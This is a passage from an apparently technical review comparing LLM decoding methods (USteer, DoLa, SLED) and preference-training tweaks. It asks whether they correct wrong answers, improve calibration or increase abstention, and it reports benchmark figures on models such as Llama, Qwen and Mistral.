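USteer makes sampled text more predictable, so it might only have the same effect as lowering the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the small Llama model picked its top token 81.1% of the time with USteer and 77.6% without it. Liu and colleagues reply that answers still get longer as the temperature rises, with or without steering. The greedy results are better evidence against the objection, because greedy decoding is the limit of lowering the temperature. It reached only 50.9% on CommonsenseQA without USteer, compared with 54.1% with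 it.

The gains also don't depend on one particular score. On Qwen-2.5-3B, steering with the ordinary top probability helped on all four datasets, though less than the main score did on three of them. The paper reports no test with a random step of the same length. Such a test matters because the score's ability to spot errors doesn't explain the results well. For the small Llama model on StrategyQA, the score at the last three layers separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.52, barely better than chance, yet USteer gained the most there.

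Most of the improvement came from uncertain answers. On the small Llama model, accuracy rose by 6.7 points among the least confident quarter of answers and 2.6 points overall, so it rose by about 1.2 points among the other three quarters. DoLa gained 3.8 points among the least confident quarter and 0.7 points overall, so it must have lost about 0.3 points among the rest. Liu and colleagues warn that USteer may reinforce a confident mistake.

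### Better answers, better probabilities or more refusals

Papers often say a method reduces hallucination when it corrects false answers, lowers the model's confidence to match its accuracy, or makes the model decline questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and has an average confidence of 0.7. Correcting five false answers leaves 35. Lowering average confidence to 0.6 without changing any answers makes it match the accuracy, but leaves all 40 false answers. Making the model decline 20 questions, 15 of which it would have got wrong, leaves 25 false answers but also reduces the number of right ones to 55.

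DoLa's original results combine two of these. TruthfulQA's judge counts "I have no comment" as truthful but uninformative, and all four LLaMA models gave that answer less often with DoLa. In the 33-billion-parameter model, its share fell from 38.1% to 8.2%. The share of true and informative answers rose from 31.7% to 49.1%, but the share of false answers also rose, from 37.5% to 43.6%. For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, the model answered "I have no comment" without DoLa, but with DoLa it answered that red shoes make it harder to hide.

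*Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on probabilities. It compares decoding methods on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On trivia questions, DoLa lowered the average entropy of the token distributions by 41% to 62% compared with greedy decoding, as we might expect from its cut-off. The paper also measures how well discarding the most uncertain outputs removes the worst ones. Averaged over question answering, summarisation, translation and coding, DoLa did worse than greedy decoding in five of six comparisons. DoLa therefore made the models more confident without making their uncertainty more useful for identifying bad outputs. This measure depends only on the ranking of outputs, so it can't establish whether calibration got worse.

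SLED did far worse in the same study, but its scores were evidently not normalised, so they are weak evidence about its calibration. Its average negative log-probabilities were below −1,700, and the negative log of a real probability can't be less than zero.

| Method | More right answers | Better-calibrated probabilities | More abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa | On the original LLaMA models, but rarely on later ones | Not shown; confidence rises | No, fewer refusals on LLaMA |
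| SLED | Yes, according to its developers | Not shown | Not shown |
| USteer | Small gains on most tasks | Not shown; confidence rises | Not shown |

None of these methods has been shown to fix confident errors. Huang and colleagues tried five remedies at inference time, including DoLa, prompts that urge caution, and asking the model to correct itself. None of the five removed more than about 8% of confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers.

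They had more success with training. Preference training usually rewards a model for widening the margin between a preferred answer and a rejected one, but they limited how far that margin could grow. After several passes over the training data, Mistral-7B made up to 35.3% fewer confident errors than with the standard method. This was a reduction of 850 errors, which implies a fall from about 2,400 to 1,560. That is still more than the 1,366 that Huang and colleagues counted for the publicly released instruction-tuned Mistral, so the limit may mainly have prevented damage from the extra training.
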